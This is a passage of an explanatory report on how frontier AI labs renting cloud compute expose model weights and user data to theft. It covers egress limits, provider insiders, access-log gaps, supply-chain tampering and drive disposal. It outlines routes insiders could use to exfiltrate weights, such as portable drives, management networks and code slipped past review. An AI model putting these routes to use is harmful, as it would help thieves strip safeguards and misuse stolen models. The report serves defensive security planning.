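# How renting cloud compute exposes frontier AI labs' models and customer data to theft

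## What does a frontier lab place on rented machines, and who controls them?

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models. Training a model and then answering requests from millions of users takes huge numbers of accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation with their own fast memory. Most labs rent at least some of this equipment from cloud providers, companies that rent out computers they own or control. A lab that does so is a tenant, and its work runs on machines that another company installs, repairs and disposes of, often in a building where the lab has no staff.

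Banks and hospitals also rent computers this way. Renting probably improves security for most of them, because a large provider can afford better guards and engineers than they can. A frontier lab's position is more difficult because so much of its value is in files that a thief can copy while leaving the originals in place.

### What a thief would want

The most valuable of these files hold the model's weights, the long list of numbers that make up a trained model. Training adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs are good, and afterwards they stay fixed. To answer a request, the machine runs a series of multiplications and additions using the weights. Anyone who has a copy of them and knows the architecture, meaning the layout of the calculations, can run the model on other hardware without the lab's permission or knowledge. RAND, an American research organisation, notes in its 2024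 report on securing model weights that a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. Labs and policymakers now use much of that report's vocabulary.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model, which is far cheaper. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, compared with an estimated running cost of less than half a cent for about 750 words.

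Theft also removes the lab's control over what the model does. Many safeguards are in the weights themselves, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version. The agenda also warns that a rival state could use theft to erase years of technological disadvantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a thief isn't constrained by a reputation or a legal department, as a company releasing a model is. No one can recall a copy once it is out. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, by 2024 in which a copy of one of the most capable models of its time got out.

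Weights are only part of what ends up on rented machines. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defence against the strongest states, also list research and software, the inputs to models and their outputs. In practice a provider's machines may hold all of the following:

- **Training checkpoints.** A training run saves a snapshot of the weights at intervals, so that it can resume after a crash. A late snapshot is nearly as good as the finished model.
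- **Code and research know-how.** Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, report that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief who learns the methods behind such gains can apply them to models of their own.
- **Encryption keys.** A common key is 256 bits long, or 32 bytes. It is worth nothing alone and a great deal to someone who already has the encrypted file.
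- **Users' prompts and the model's outputs.** These can contain medical details, unpublished source code or legal advice. Outputs have a second use for a thief, who can train an imitation of the model on them.

Apart from the checkpoints, these things are small, or valuable even in small pieces. A single stolen conversation may be damaging, for example. Much of the thinking about how to defend model weights starts from their large size.

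### How large the weights are

The size is the number of weights (engineers also say parameters) multiplied by the space each one takes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. Take one trillion, at one byte each:

$$10^{12} \text{ parameters} \times 1 \text{ byte} = 10^{12} \text{ bytes} = 1 \text{ terabyte}$$

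A model with one trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. A lab that spreads it evenly over a server with eight accelerators puts 125 gigabytes on each. At two bytes per parameter, both figures double.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS based on interviews with 21 experts, calls model weights "uniquely defensible" because of their size. Nobody can memorise a terabyte or read it out over the phone, and sending that much data over a network unnoticed is harder than sending a document.

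A terabyte of weights is small by data-centre standards. CoreWeave, a neocloud (one of the newer providers that mainly rent out AI chips), lets customers connect to its network at 10 to 400 gigabits per second, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. At full speed, the slowest of these connections would carry a terabyte in about 13 minutes and the fastest in 20 seconds. The weights' size protects them only where someone has set an egress limit, a cap on how fast data can leave. RAND gives the example of a research server that may return no more than 400 kilobytes an hour, at which rate a terabyte would take about 285 years.

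A thief may not need the whole terabyte, though. RAND points out that models still work decently with only 4 bits per weight, which halves the amount of data to steal in this example. It adds that for models that use only some of their weights at a time, even a quarter of the total might provide dangerous capabilities. Together, these reduce one terabyte to 125 gigabytes, close to RAND's advice to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller than the real one. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) instead treats a partial copy as far less valuable than a full one. That is an assumption in the paper's model of the attacker, so a lab setting an egress limit would be wiser to plan on RAND's figure.

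The same paper does not consider theft by physical insiders, who can bypass an egress limit by copying the weights onto a USB drive. This omission matters for renting because the people with physical access to rented machines mostly work for the provider or its contractors.

### From storage to accelerator memory

Encryption is the other obvious defence, but it has limits. Suppose a lab starts a new server to answer users' requests. The weights begin as an encrypted file on storage drives, perhaps elsewhere in the same data centre. The key is kept in a key management service (KMS), which stores keys and controls who may use them. The file is still encrypted when it crosses the network to the server. The server then presents its credentials to the KMS, obtains the means to decrypt the file, and does so. From then on, the weights are readable in the server's main memory.

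*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes the remaining steps. The server sends the weights to accelerator memory over PCIe, the internal link between main memory and the accelerators. The weights stay there for as long as the service runs, possibly through millions of requests, and the accelerators read them again for each piece of text they generate. On an ordinary server, the weights are unencrypted in main memory, on the link and in accelerator memory.

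Chips ordinarily need unencrypted data to compute. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for models of this size and speed. The weights, the user's prompt and the reply must therefore all be unencrypted somewhere in the machine during computation. Security engineers call this data in use, as distinct from data in storage or in transit. Confidential computing, a hardware protection for data in use that is meant to shut out even the machine's owner, reduces this exposure but does not eliminate it. On NVIDIA's recent accelerators it encrypts the PCIe link, but according to Jain and colleagues it only controls access to accelerator memory, and the contents remain plaintext. Thiergart and colleagues likewise call for tamper protection around the chip and its memory because the data there is unencrypted during computation.

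Jain and colleagues argue that model weights are more exposed when a lab serves a model than when it trains one. During training, they say, the weights change constantly and stay within a few tightly managed clusters. Once the model is in service, the lab copies a fixed version to many sites, where each copy sits in accelerator memory for long periods. Their argument seems right for memory, but they pass over the checkpoints that a training run leaves in storage.

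### The forms of renting

Who can reach the weights along this path depends on what the lab rents. The table shows who usually controls what, but contracts vary, most of all when the lab rents a whole site.

| Form | Building | Hardware | Host software | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model on the provider's own AI platform | Provider or its landlord | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Virtual machines | Provider or its landlord | Provider | Provider runs the hypervisor; lab runs what is inside the virtual machine | Lab sets the rules, often inside the provider's KMS |
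| Bare metal | Provider or its landlord | Provider | Lab, from the operating system up | Lab, in its own KMS or the provider's |
| Whole leased site | Provider or a developer; lab may negotiate guarding and entry | Usually the provider | Lab, or the provider under contract | Usually the lab |
| Colocation | Another company | Lab | Lab | Lab |

The lab gives up the most control in the first row. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells access to other companies' models through a platform called Bedrock. AWS's *Data protection* explains that after a model's maker delivers the model, AWS copies the software that runs it into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates. The maker has no access to those accounts, their logs or customers' prompts. This appeals to customers who distrust the lab, but it also means the lab depends on AWS to keep that copy safe.

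When a lab's model runs on a cloud provider's machines, users' data goes there too. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting, required for some models, that lets AWS keep prompts and outputs for its own human reviewers to read. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks for which AWS may store data for up to 30 days. AWS does not share the data with the model's maker in either case.

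A lab that rents virtual machines runs its own service on them. The provider divides each physical server using a hypervisor, software that creates and controls several virtual machines. The lab has full control inside the machines it rents but none over the layers beneath them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that even where the provider bars its operators from logging in to a tenant's machines, there is typically still a control plane, a set of administration interfaces through which someone can shut a machine down, duplicate it or change its security settings. Providers often describe the split as "shared responsibility". In AWS's version, AWS protects the infrastructure while the customer looks after its own content and settings. This division of duties does not by itself limit what the provider's staff are technically able to do.

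A bare-metal server has no hypervisor, and the tenant gets the whole machine and installs its own operating system. CoreWeave rents out such servers, chiefly for speed, and keeps tenants apart with data processing units, small processors that take over a server's networking and security tasks. The provider therefore still has a computer inside the tenant's server. It usually has a second, the management controller, which lets operators restart, inspect and reinstall the machine remotely. Jain and colleagues treat a rented virtual machine as comparable to bare metal, which is fair for the attackers they consider, namely neighbouring tenants and people who tap the hardware. They expressly do not defend against someone who has taken over the hypervisor. A provider's own administrator may be in that position, and bare metal protects better than a virtual machine against such a person.

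A lab that leases a whole site shares its machines with no other customers, though the provider's technicians and guards are normally still there. In colocation, the lab buys the servers and places them in a building that another company runs. That company supplies power, cooling and physical security, and often technicians who will handle a customer's equipment on request. The lab then has full control of the software and encryption keys, but not of the room.

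Where the table says "or its landlord", further companies may be involved. CoreWeave ran 43 data centres at the end of 2025 and says nine of the ten leading model providers use its services. It tells investors in a filing that its existing data centres are in leased buildings where, depending on the lease and the number of other tenants, it "may or may not control some or all of the infrastructure". That passage is about generators and fuel tanks and doesn't show that a landlord's staff can reach the servers, but the same filing lists a security breach at a data centre facility among the risks to the business. A lab that rents from such a provider has a contract with the provider, which leases from a landlord with its own guards and maintenance firms, so the lab may never have dealt with most of the companies involved.

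### A common scale for attackers and defences

Whether any of these arrangements is safe depends on who is attacking. RAND sorts attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should probably withstand it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the OC definitions, which give rough upper bounds on the people, time and money behind a single operation.

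| Category | Who | People and time | Budget | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professionals after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates; insiders | Ten experienced people, several months; insiders have far less but start with access | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state hacking groups, standard operations | 100 people, a year | $10 million | SL4 |
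| OC5 | The most capable states, top priorities | 1,000 people, years | $1 billion | SL5 |

The top states can each mount more than 100 OC4 attacks a year. Drawing on interviews with 32 experts, RAND lists the minimum measures it thinks a lab would need at each security level. It offers the lists for calibration and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

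Ordinary cloud data centres are RAND's physical-security measure for SL1, the bottom of this scale, and a standard provider's guarded building also meets the physical-security requirement for SL2. Neither level accounts for insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2.

The requirements for a cloud provider change sharply at SL3, the first security level that covers insider threats. The lab's weights can no longer be on a machine that other organisations use. The cloud network must be reserved for sensitive data, and RAND gives the example of AWS GovCloud rather than standard AWS. The guards must come from the lab or a high-end security firm, not the building's owner.

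SL4 adds confidential computing, "when available", and puts the weights on isolated hardware in at least a dedicated room, with physical limits on how fast data can leave. RAND suspects that standard cloud service cannot meet this level, though a more tailored service might. RAND considered SL5 impossible for anyone to meet in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues are trying to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029.

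The scale does not quite fit renting, because its OC3 insiders are people within the lab, such as a senior member of the research team. A technician at the cloud provider may have similar access but works for someone else. RAND deals with such outsiders mainly through rules about suppliers. At SL3, any supplier whose staff could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the lab itself, and no third-party service may have access to the weights. Read literally, the second rule would keep a model that needs SL3 protection off a cloud provider's own AI platform.

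## Which people at a cloud provider can reach a lab's model?

A cloud provider has to give some people deep access to its machines so they can replace failed parts, patch the software beneath the tenants' work, and help when a customer's service goes down. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, guidance for running confidential AI models on servers that the model's owner doesn't control, lists six positions from which such a person might see weights, keys or the contents of memory: host, hypervisor, storage, network, data centre and support. NVIDIA's design aims to block access from all six, which are possible ways in on an ordinary rented server.

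Google Cloud (2025) describes in some detail how it controls its own staff. Much of what outsiders know about these jobs comes from such documents, which are companies' accounts of themselves. Google is one of the best-resourced providers, so a lab that rents from a newer one should probably expect weaker controls. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's own document, Anthropic expects its exposure to grow as it adds computing capacity at providers whose security varies in maturity.

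### Permission and ability

A provider's list of authorised people is a poor guide to how many could steal a model, because permission to use a system is different from the ability to read what is in it. A storage administrator may be allowed to move, copy and delete a lab's encrypted file without being able to read the weights inside. The engineer who updates the hypervisor has no permission to look at a tenant's memory, but works on software that can ordinarily read all of it.

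In an online discussion of Habryka's post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic doubted that thousands of people at the company's partners had authorised access to its weights. Habryka replied that what mattered was how many had physical or digital access to the machines that process the weights. He had earlier guessed that 2,000 to 3,000 people had access of that sort. Karnofsky guessed that someone who can merely log in to those machines would find it quite difficult to get the weights out. Both could be right, since they were counting different things, but neither offered a headcount or a test.

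RAND sees an opportunity in the fact that most work with a model doesn't require reading its weights. A lab can make people use an interface that answers requests but can't release the weights file. This helps protect against the lab's own researchers, who work through the interface, but most provider insiders work on the systems beneath it.

### People who handle the hardware

Data-centre technicians open servers to replace drives, memory, cables and accelerators. Few of a provider's employees get that close to the hardware. *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center* (Wong, 2020) reports that only about one percent of Google's staff visit one, and ServeTheHome, a trade publication, reports that Google allows only the technicians and engineers who need to be there onto the data-centre floor. Technicians normally have no login to a tenant's machine. The drives hold encrypted files,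 so a technician who stole one couldn't read them without the key.

To steal the weights, the technician would have to read them unencrypted from main memory or accelerator memory, or make the server run software of the technician's choosing. Removing the memory chips is a poor method because they lose their contents soon after the power goes, and reading them in a running machine takes equipment and skill that the technician's job doesn't require. Getting software onto the server can be easier. Google Cloud's *How Google protects the physical-to-logical space in a data center* (2024) describes the conventional data centre as an open floor where anyone present could plug a USB stick carrying malware into an exposed port. Google removes or disables such ports on its own machines, locks down the rest in firmware (the low-level software built into the hardware), and "in certain scenarios" puts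 the racks inside locked enclosures.

A thief could also use a machine's management controller to make it start up with different software. Restarting clears the weights from memory, so the thief would have to wait for the lab to load the model again onto the altered system. At Google, the controller also reports login attempts, inserted devices and tamper alarms. To guard against a compromised controller, Google uses a hardware root of trust, a mechanism for proving that the controller's software started up unaltered.

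Badge readers and cameras record a technician's movements, and on Google's hardened machines sensors record the opening of the rack and the server. If a rack door alarm coincides with a signal that someone has opened a server's case, the affected programs can automatically shut down and wipe their sensitive data while the network cuts off the rack. Google's conclusion that an intruder who reaches a machine "can't extract any data" seems too strong, because the defence works only if the sensors fire before the data leaves. A legitimate repair also opens the door and the case, so somebody must tell the system when to expect one, which gives a technician on a scheduled job a better chance of going unnoticed than a burglar.

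Outside contractors may get almost as close. They include guards, cooling engineers, cleaners, and specialists from the companies that made the hardware. They normally need access to the room or one piece of equipment, usually under escort. To steal anything, a contractor would need an inattentive escort or a repair job that justified opening the right server. Even Google Cloud keeps some of its servers in other companies' data centres, so the visitor log and cameras may belong to a landlord rather than the provider. These records are much better at showing where a person stood than what a device in that person's hand was doing.

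Other contractors never visit the building. Google uses outside firms for some customer support and says it assesses their security and privacy. It also publishes a list of its subprocessors, the companies that handle customers' data on its behalf. A firm that repairs pumps doesn't handle that data, so such a list may not include everyone who can physically reach a server.

### People who work at a distance

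The engineer who maintains the hypervisor, the firmware and the programs that install and monitor servers may never see the machine. On a server without confidential computing, a hypervisor can read the memory of the virtual machines it runs, and a host administrator doing this is the first item on NVIDIA's list of threats. The engineer has no reason to read that memory in normal work. A thief would need either elevated rights on the particular server that holds the weights or a way to slip altered code into an update that reaches it. On bare metal, the engineer would have to go through firmware, the network hardware or the management controller.

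An engineer can also reach data without having personal permission to read it. At Google, programs have their own identities, which they use to get data from other services. The company limits who can change a program with a given identity, generally to the site reliability engineers who keep that service running. But anyone who can change the program can in effect use its permissions. Google tries to prevent this with a system that checks whether production software has been reviewed and approved before it runs. Google says this "reduces the potential" for one person, or one hijacked account, to act alone. Two engineers working together could still get past this check, as could one engineer with a careless reviewer.

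Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* lists installing and maintaining individual physical machines among the tasks of production services, along with handling users' data. So software determines what goes onto a newly installed server, and a person who could corrupt that software wouldn't need to visit the rack. The record of the corruption would be in the provider's deployment logs, which its central security team reads but the tenant doesn't.

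According to Google Cloud, its staff most often ask for access to customer data to resolve support tickets. Support engineers start with little access. If a customer were locked out of a storage container, for example, the customer would let the engineer see low-sensitivity details such as the container's name. To reach the contents, a thief in that role would have to escalate the case to an engineering team or persuade the customer to grant wider permissions. A lab can also expose data by accident. When a program crashes, it may save a copy of its memory for debugging, and a lab that attaches this file to a ticket could be sharing prompts or pieces of the weights.

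Google loosens these rules during an outage, when its engineers may use tools that reach customer data directly, without the customer's approval. The tools log each access and the reason for it, and the engineers still cannot bypass the list of people allowed to access that resource. The exception is hard to avoid, because a customer whose systems are down may be unable to approve anything. But it also applies when everyone is busiest and unusual access is easiest to explain.

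Administrators who manage identities and keys may pose the greatest risk, even without access to the rack or the host software. Through administrative interfaces, they control which accounts exist, what each may do, and who may copy a disk or change a security rule. The key management service (KMS) relies on those permissions. It usually keeps the keys themselves hidden, but it will decrypt data, or supply the means to do so, for any approved account. A thief who has a copy of the encrypted file can therefore decrypt it by getting an account approved, without seeing those keys.

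NVIDIA recommends that the people who release keys not administer the host or the virtual machines by default, and that the people who run the hosts not hold the keys. A theft would then require someone from each group, or one person who still had both kinds of access. Both the change to the approved list and the later use of the key should appear in logs. A tenant can also store its keys with a third party outside the provider's infrastructure. Google offers this, and each request to decrypt stored data with a key comes with a stated reason that the customer must approve. External keys protect the stored file well but don't protect the decrypted copy in memory.

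Security analysts read the logs meant to detect misuse by everyone else. These logs record who did what and when, and they may contain users' prompts if an application logs its traffic. Analysts may also look at the machines themselves. Google gives the example of detecting bitcoin mining on a customer's virtual machine. It investigates, confirms that malware is using up the machine's capacity, and removes it. The example shows that the provider can, when it chooses, act on what runs inside a customer's virtual machine.

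To steal a model, an analyst would have to use an investigation as a pretext for copying it. Helping an accomplice seems easier, since the analyst would only have to dismiss the alert about the accomplice's activity. Google keeps its investigators separate from the core engineering teams and uses both internal and independent auditors, so a second person may notice. Tenants never learn how often auditors re-examine alerts that an analyst has closed.

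### People who give the orders

An executive typically has no login to a tenant's server, but has authority over people who do and over the rules they follow. Two-person approval depends on two people judging a request independently, which is harder if both report to the person who wants it granted. To reach a lab's model, an executive would usually have to get several employees to cooperate, or invent a plausible business reason so that they don't realise what they are helping with. The logs would record the employees and the stated reason, but might not record the executive. It is disputed whether labs' security promises cover such executives.

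Governments can also order a cloud provider to hand over a customer's data. Google says that demands from third parties are rare, that only its legal team can generate the justification required for this kind of access, and that it notifies the customer when the law permits. The law sometimes forbids notice, so a provider could hand over a lab's data without breaking its own rules and without the lab knowing, although this would be legally compelled disclosure rather than theft.

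### How the weights would leave

Someone who has reached the unencrypted weights still has a very large file to move. IAPS distinguishes three electronic ways out of a data centre: the main network, the separate network that operators use for management, and covert channels, which hide data in something that looks innocent. Engineers give network speeds in bits and file sizes in bytes, with eight bits to a byte, so one terabyte over a link of 1 gigabit per second takes

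$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12} \text{ bits}}{10^{9} \text{ bits per second}} = 8{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 2.2 \text{ hours}$$

At 1 megabyte per second, transferring the same file takes about 11.6 days. The table also includes slower rates and a smaller file of 125 gigabytes, which might be enough for a thief who compresses the weights and takes only the most useful part.

| Rate of transfer | 1 terabyte | 125 gigabytes |
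|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 35 hours |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days | 14.5 days |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years | 145 days |

An egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave a network, moves a thief to a lower row of this table. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one of the few such limits that a lab has discussed in public. Anthropic applies it to the secure environments that hold its weights, and its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. It hoped eventually to set the limit so low that even a thief who had broken into much of the rest of the system would find it very hard to finish before being noticed. It said the work had also forced it to learn where its data was flowing, and that it might eventually have to keep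 weights on networks with no outside connection.

Anthropic called these controls preliminary when it announced them in May 2025. Its February 2026 *Risk Report* listed them first among ten notable controls, but described them only as making the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. Neither document gives the actual rate, so an outsider cannot tell which row of the table applies.

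The outbound rate can't be arbitrarily low, because a model in service has to send out its answers. In a hypothetical example, a group of servers that sends 1,000 replies per second, each of 5 kilobytes (roughly 800 words), needs 5 megabytes per second. If the lab allows 10 percent more for busy periods, a thief who used only that margin would have half a megabyte per second, enough to remove 125 gigabytes in about three days or a terabyte in 23. A lab can narrow the margin by checking that each server's output matches the requests it received. But it also has to allow much faster transfers somewhere, because a new server must load the whole model within a reasonable time.

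A limit's value to a tenant depends heavily on who operates it. A limit that runs on the lab's own software does not stop the provider's staff from making a copy at a lower layer, such as the hypervisor or the storage system. A limit that runs on the provider's network equipment depends on the people who configure that equipment. The management network may bypass both kinds of limit, and a management link running at 1 gigabit per second could carry a terabyte in a little over two hours.

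Anthropic's other controls have a similar gap. Several govern its own employees and laptops: a second employee must approve requests for access to weights, only approved software can run on employees' devices, and only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to the systems that hold the weights. These are good defences against a stolen password, but a provider's hypervisor engineer doesn't log in through any of them. Another control stops anyone from writing weights to storage outside Anthropic's perimeter. It uses the cloud's own policy system, so it is presumably only as trustworthy as the people who administer that system.

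Someone can also bypass the network by carrying data out on a portable drive. A pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte, and a fast one can be filled in under 20 minutes. A person who carries it out at the end of an eight-hour shift has moved data at an average of about 35 megabytes per second, 35 times the rate in the table's second row, and network monitoring would not detect it. The physical equivalent of an egress limit is a search at the door. Google Cloud tracks its equipment with bar codes and asset tags, and uses metal detectors and video surveillance to help stop equipment leaving the floor without authorisation. These measures are better suited to catching a missing server component than a small drive that was never in the inventory, which only the metal detectors have much chance of catching.

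The provider's division of labour gives some protection against this kind of theft. Technicians can carry drives out of the building but usually can't read the weights on them, and the host engineers who might be able to read the weights usually work elsewhere. Stealing the weights on a drive therefore takes either two people who trust each other or one person with both kinds of access. People with both should be rare at a large provider, but a small one with a handful of staff on a night shift may not be able to separate the two jobs.

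### What a tenant can check

The usual controls on staff are background checks, escorts for visitors, two-person approval and access logs. A background check covers a person's past, so it misses an employee who later runs into debt or meets a foreign recruiter. An escort helps only if they understand what the visitor is doing to the server. Software can enforce approval and logging every time, so these two controls can cover far more activity, and a provider's assurances depend mostly on them.

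Google's written rules give its employees no access to customer data by default. To get access, they must be on the right access list, use a trusted device, sign in with a physical security key and give a reason that the tools can evaluate, such as a ticket number. It is less clear whether a second person must always approve. Google's statement of principles says staff can't access customer data unless another individual approves, but its list of conditions requires a colleague's approval only "if required by the tools". The two may describe the same practice, but a lab would want to know which tools, if any, don't require approval.

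Customers were once expected to trust providers on nearly all of this. TechTarget's *Google tool signals move to greater cloud transparency* quotes the Gartner analyst Steve Riley, who summarised the providers' message as "Trust us", and notes that clients cannot examine what happens inside a public cloud's data centres. The article describes Google's Access Transparency, which shows customers a log of what Google's administrators did with their content. A companion service, Access Approval, lets customers refuse administrators' requests for access. Both tools are improvements, but they cover only the services that support them.

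The log also has gaps by design. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* (2025) lists the cases in which an access to content doesn't appear:

- the law forbids Google to tell the customer;
- the customer granted the access through its own permission settings, in which case a different log records it, if the customer has switched that log on;
- the access doesn't target customer data, as when an engineer asks for the average size of records across many customers;
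- the content is a public identifier, such as the name of a virtual machine;
- the access comes from Google's standard automated systems, running code that has passed review.

The last exclusion, for automated access, matters most for theft, because an engineer who got malicious code through review could use it to read a tenant's data without leaving an entry in the tenant's log. The tenant depends entirely on the reviewers to catch such code. The exclusion is still reasonable, because automated systems handle customers' data constantly and a log of every access would be useless.

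Labs can write security requirements into their contracts. In its 2025 document, Anthropic says that third-party partners must match its own controls, including multi-party code review, separation between customers, protection against insider threats, audit logging, penetration testing and approval of access. It is much harder to check what happens in practice, such as whether a technician was escorted on a particular day. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that outsiders may struggle to verify a provider's limits on its own operators. They give one example of a third party doing so, for AWS's Nitro System, which is designed to give operators no means of access.

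IAPS found that no security standard exists specifically for AI data centres, so outside auditors rely on general certifications that weren't written to protect a terabyte of model weights. A large lab can negotiate for more than an ordinary customer gets, perhaps its own guards or a right to inspect, but it still mostly sees records that the provider chose to make and keep. Copying the weights doesn't disrupt the service, so the lab can't tell from an empty access log whether nobody accessed them or somebody did so in a way the log doesn't record.

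## What is exposed when servers are installed, repaired and retired?

A rented server exists for weeks or months before a lab starts using it, and often for years after the lab stops. During those periods, factory workers, shippers, repair firms and scrap dealers handle it, and few of them will ever appear in an access log that the tenant can read. The risk with a new server is tampering, since it holds no data worth stealing yet. By the end of its service, it may hold a great deal of valuable data that someone handling it could read.

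### From the factory to the first start

A contract manufacturer mounts processors, memory, accelerators and network cards on boards, loads firmware onto them and tests the result. Shippers carry the server to the data centre, sometimes through several warehouses, and technicians bolt it into a rack and connect the power and network cables. When they switch it on, the management controller starts first, and then the other parts load their own firmware. The provider's installation software puts an operating system on the drives before the tenant gets the machine.

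An attacker who changes a server's firmware in the factory, or adds a component in a warehouse, can wait until the lab loads its model weights. Microsoft, in a post about its cloud's supply chain, lists firmware tampering, hardware tampering and spyware installation among the risks to a server on its way into production.

Governments have tampered with equipment in transit. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 internal document from the US National Security Agency. It described staff intercepting servers and routers being shipped to foreign targets, fitting them with implants, repacking them and sending them on. The agency had picked its targets in advance, and a thief who wants model weights would also need to know which machines to go for. That is hard when a provider buys servers in bulk and assigns them later, but probably much easier when a lab leases a whole site,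 because anyone who learns the delivery address knows whose model the servers will run.

Providers rely heavily on signed firmware to detect such changes. The manufacturer computes a short fingerprint of the firmware file and signs it with a private key. Each time the device starts, it recomputes the fingerprint and uses a matching public key stored on the device to check the signature. If the check fails, the device doesn't run the firmware. An attacker who changes the file also changes its fingerprint, and can't sign the new one without the private key.

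This works only if the part that does the checking is sound, since altered firmware could approve anything. With a hardware root of trust, a small chip whose own code is very hard to change does the checking. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes one such chip, Titan. It sits between the memory that stores the startup code and the components that run it, including the main processor and the management controller, so it can check the code before they run it. Titan also gives the machine an identity that is hard to forge and helps Google revoke approval for code. Google needs to do this because an old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature, which shows only who released it.

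A server contains many computers besides its main processor, because drives, network cards and accelerators all run their own firmware. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre hardware, gives the example of a network adapter that someone may have reprogrammed after it left its maker. It argues that cloud providers can't rule this out with purchase contracts, or with attestation (a signed statement from the hardware about which code it is running) alone. It says the devices need protection that enforces their integrity at every stage, from design and shipping to operation.

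Signature checks also don't detect added components. If someone solders a chip onto a board to tap a connection, the chip has no firmware for the root of trust to check, so a person or a camera has to look for it.

### How Apple inspects its servers

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* gives an unusually specific account of such an inspection. It describes the servers that since 2024 have answered AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. At the factory, Apple inventories each server's components and photographs them at high resolution. It then seals the server and activates a switch that detects tampering. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again, comparing data from independent sources while an observer from outside the company monitors the process. If the server passes, Apple issues a certificate for cryptographic keys tied to its security chip. Users' devices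 won't send data to a server without a valid certificate.

Apple claims only that these measures would make large-scale tampering prohibitively expensive and likely to be discovered. It assumes that a skilled attacker might still compromise a few servers. To limit the damage, it routes requests so that nobody can direct a particular user's requests to a particular server. An attacker with one altered server would therefore see a small and unpredictable share of the traffic.

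Random routing protects model weights much less. Every server or small group of servers that runs a model holds the same weights, so a thief needs to alter only one of them to steal the model. A lab would have to rely almost entirely on the inspection to protect them.

The original scheme also depended on Apple designing the chips and running the data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published in 2026, announces an extension to Google Cloud, on NVIDIA accelerators and Intel processors, which brings Apple closer to the position of a frontier lab that rents its servers. Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the system, and nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. For components that could leak users' data if compromised, Apple requires attestation from at least two roots of trust made by independent vendors. An attacker would have to defeat both vendors' products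 to pass off an altered machine as sound. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a preview that summer.

The ledger makes it hard to slip an unknown machine into the fleet, but it can't by itself show that a listed machine left the factory unaltered. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) covers the company's controls over the system that brings these servers into service, for the period from May 2025 to April 2026. A SOC 3 is the short public version of an auditor's report and leaves out the detailed tests, so it gives a prospective customer some assurance but little to examine.

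A lab could ask its provider for a similar inspection, but that would delay delivery, and labs are usually desperate for capacity. Rushed delivery has already caused at least one security lapse. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), which draws on tests of many providers, reports that one handed over a cluster without setting a key that stops a rogue machine from reconfiguring the internal network. The provider explained that it had rushed to deliver the cluster before it finished commissioning it.

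### Repairs and returned parts

Parts fail often at a large site. If it has 10,000 drives and one percent of them fail each year, technicians remove about two a week. They fit a replacement, and the storage system rebuilds the missing data from copies on other drives. The old drive goes into a bin, and then to a shredder, a repair firm or the manufacturer, which may require its return to honour the warranty.

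The standard US reference on what to do with the data is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition, SP 800-88 Revision 2, dates from September 2025 and replaced one from 2014. Under the draft released for comment that July (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), an owner is considered to keep control of a drive sent away for maintenance if the contract protects the information on it, but to lose control of a drive that is exchanged under warranty and won't be returned.

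The repair contract for a rented server is between the provider and the manufacturer, so the lab may not know it exists. Server makers commonly sell an option to keep failed drives, and a lab would do well to insist that its provider buy it, since a drive costs almost nothing compared with a model.

Failed accelerators are expensive enough that someone will nearly always want them repaired. They rarely carry model weights out of the building, because their memory is erased when the power goes off. The replacement deserves more suspicion. It may be a refurbished unit that has passed through a repair shop and another customer's server, and it arrives when the technician is in a hurry to get the machine running. If a provider inspects new servers carefully but lets replacement parts through unchecked, tampered hardware can still get in. Any repair also breaks the server's tamper seal, so someone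 has to inspect and reseal the server afterwards for the seal to be useful.

### A new tenant on a used machine

Cloud providers also reuse servers. When one tenant's lease ends, the provider is supposed to erase the drives and install a fresh operating system before handing the machine to the next tenant. Nanos and colleagues found a provider that was passing machines between tenants without reinstalling the operating system, which they attribute to a lack of automation.

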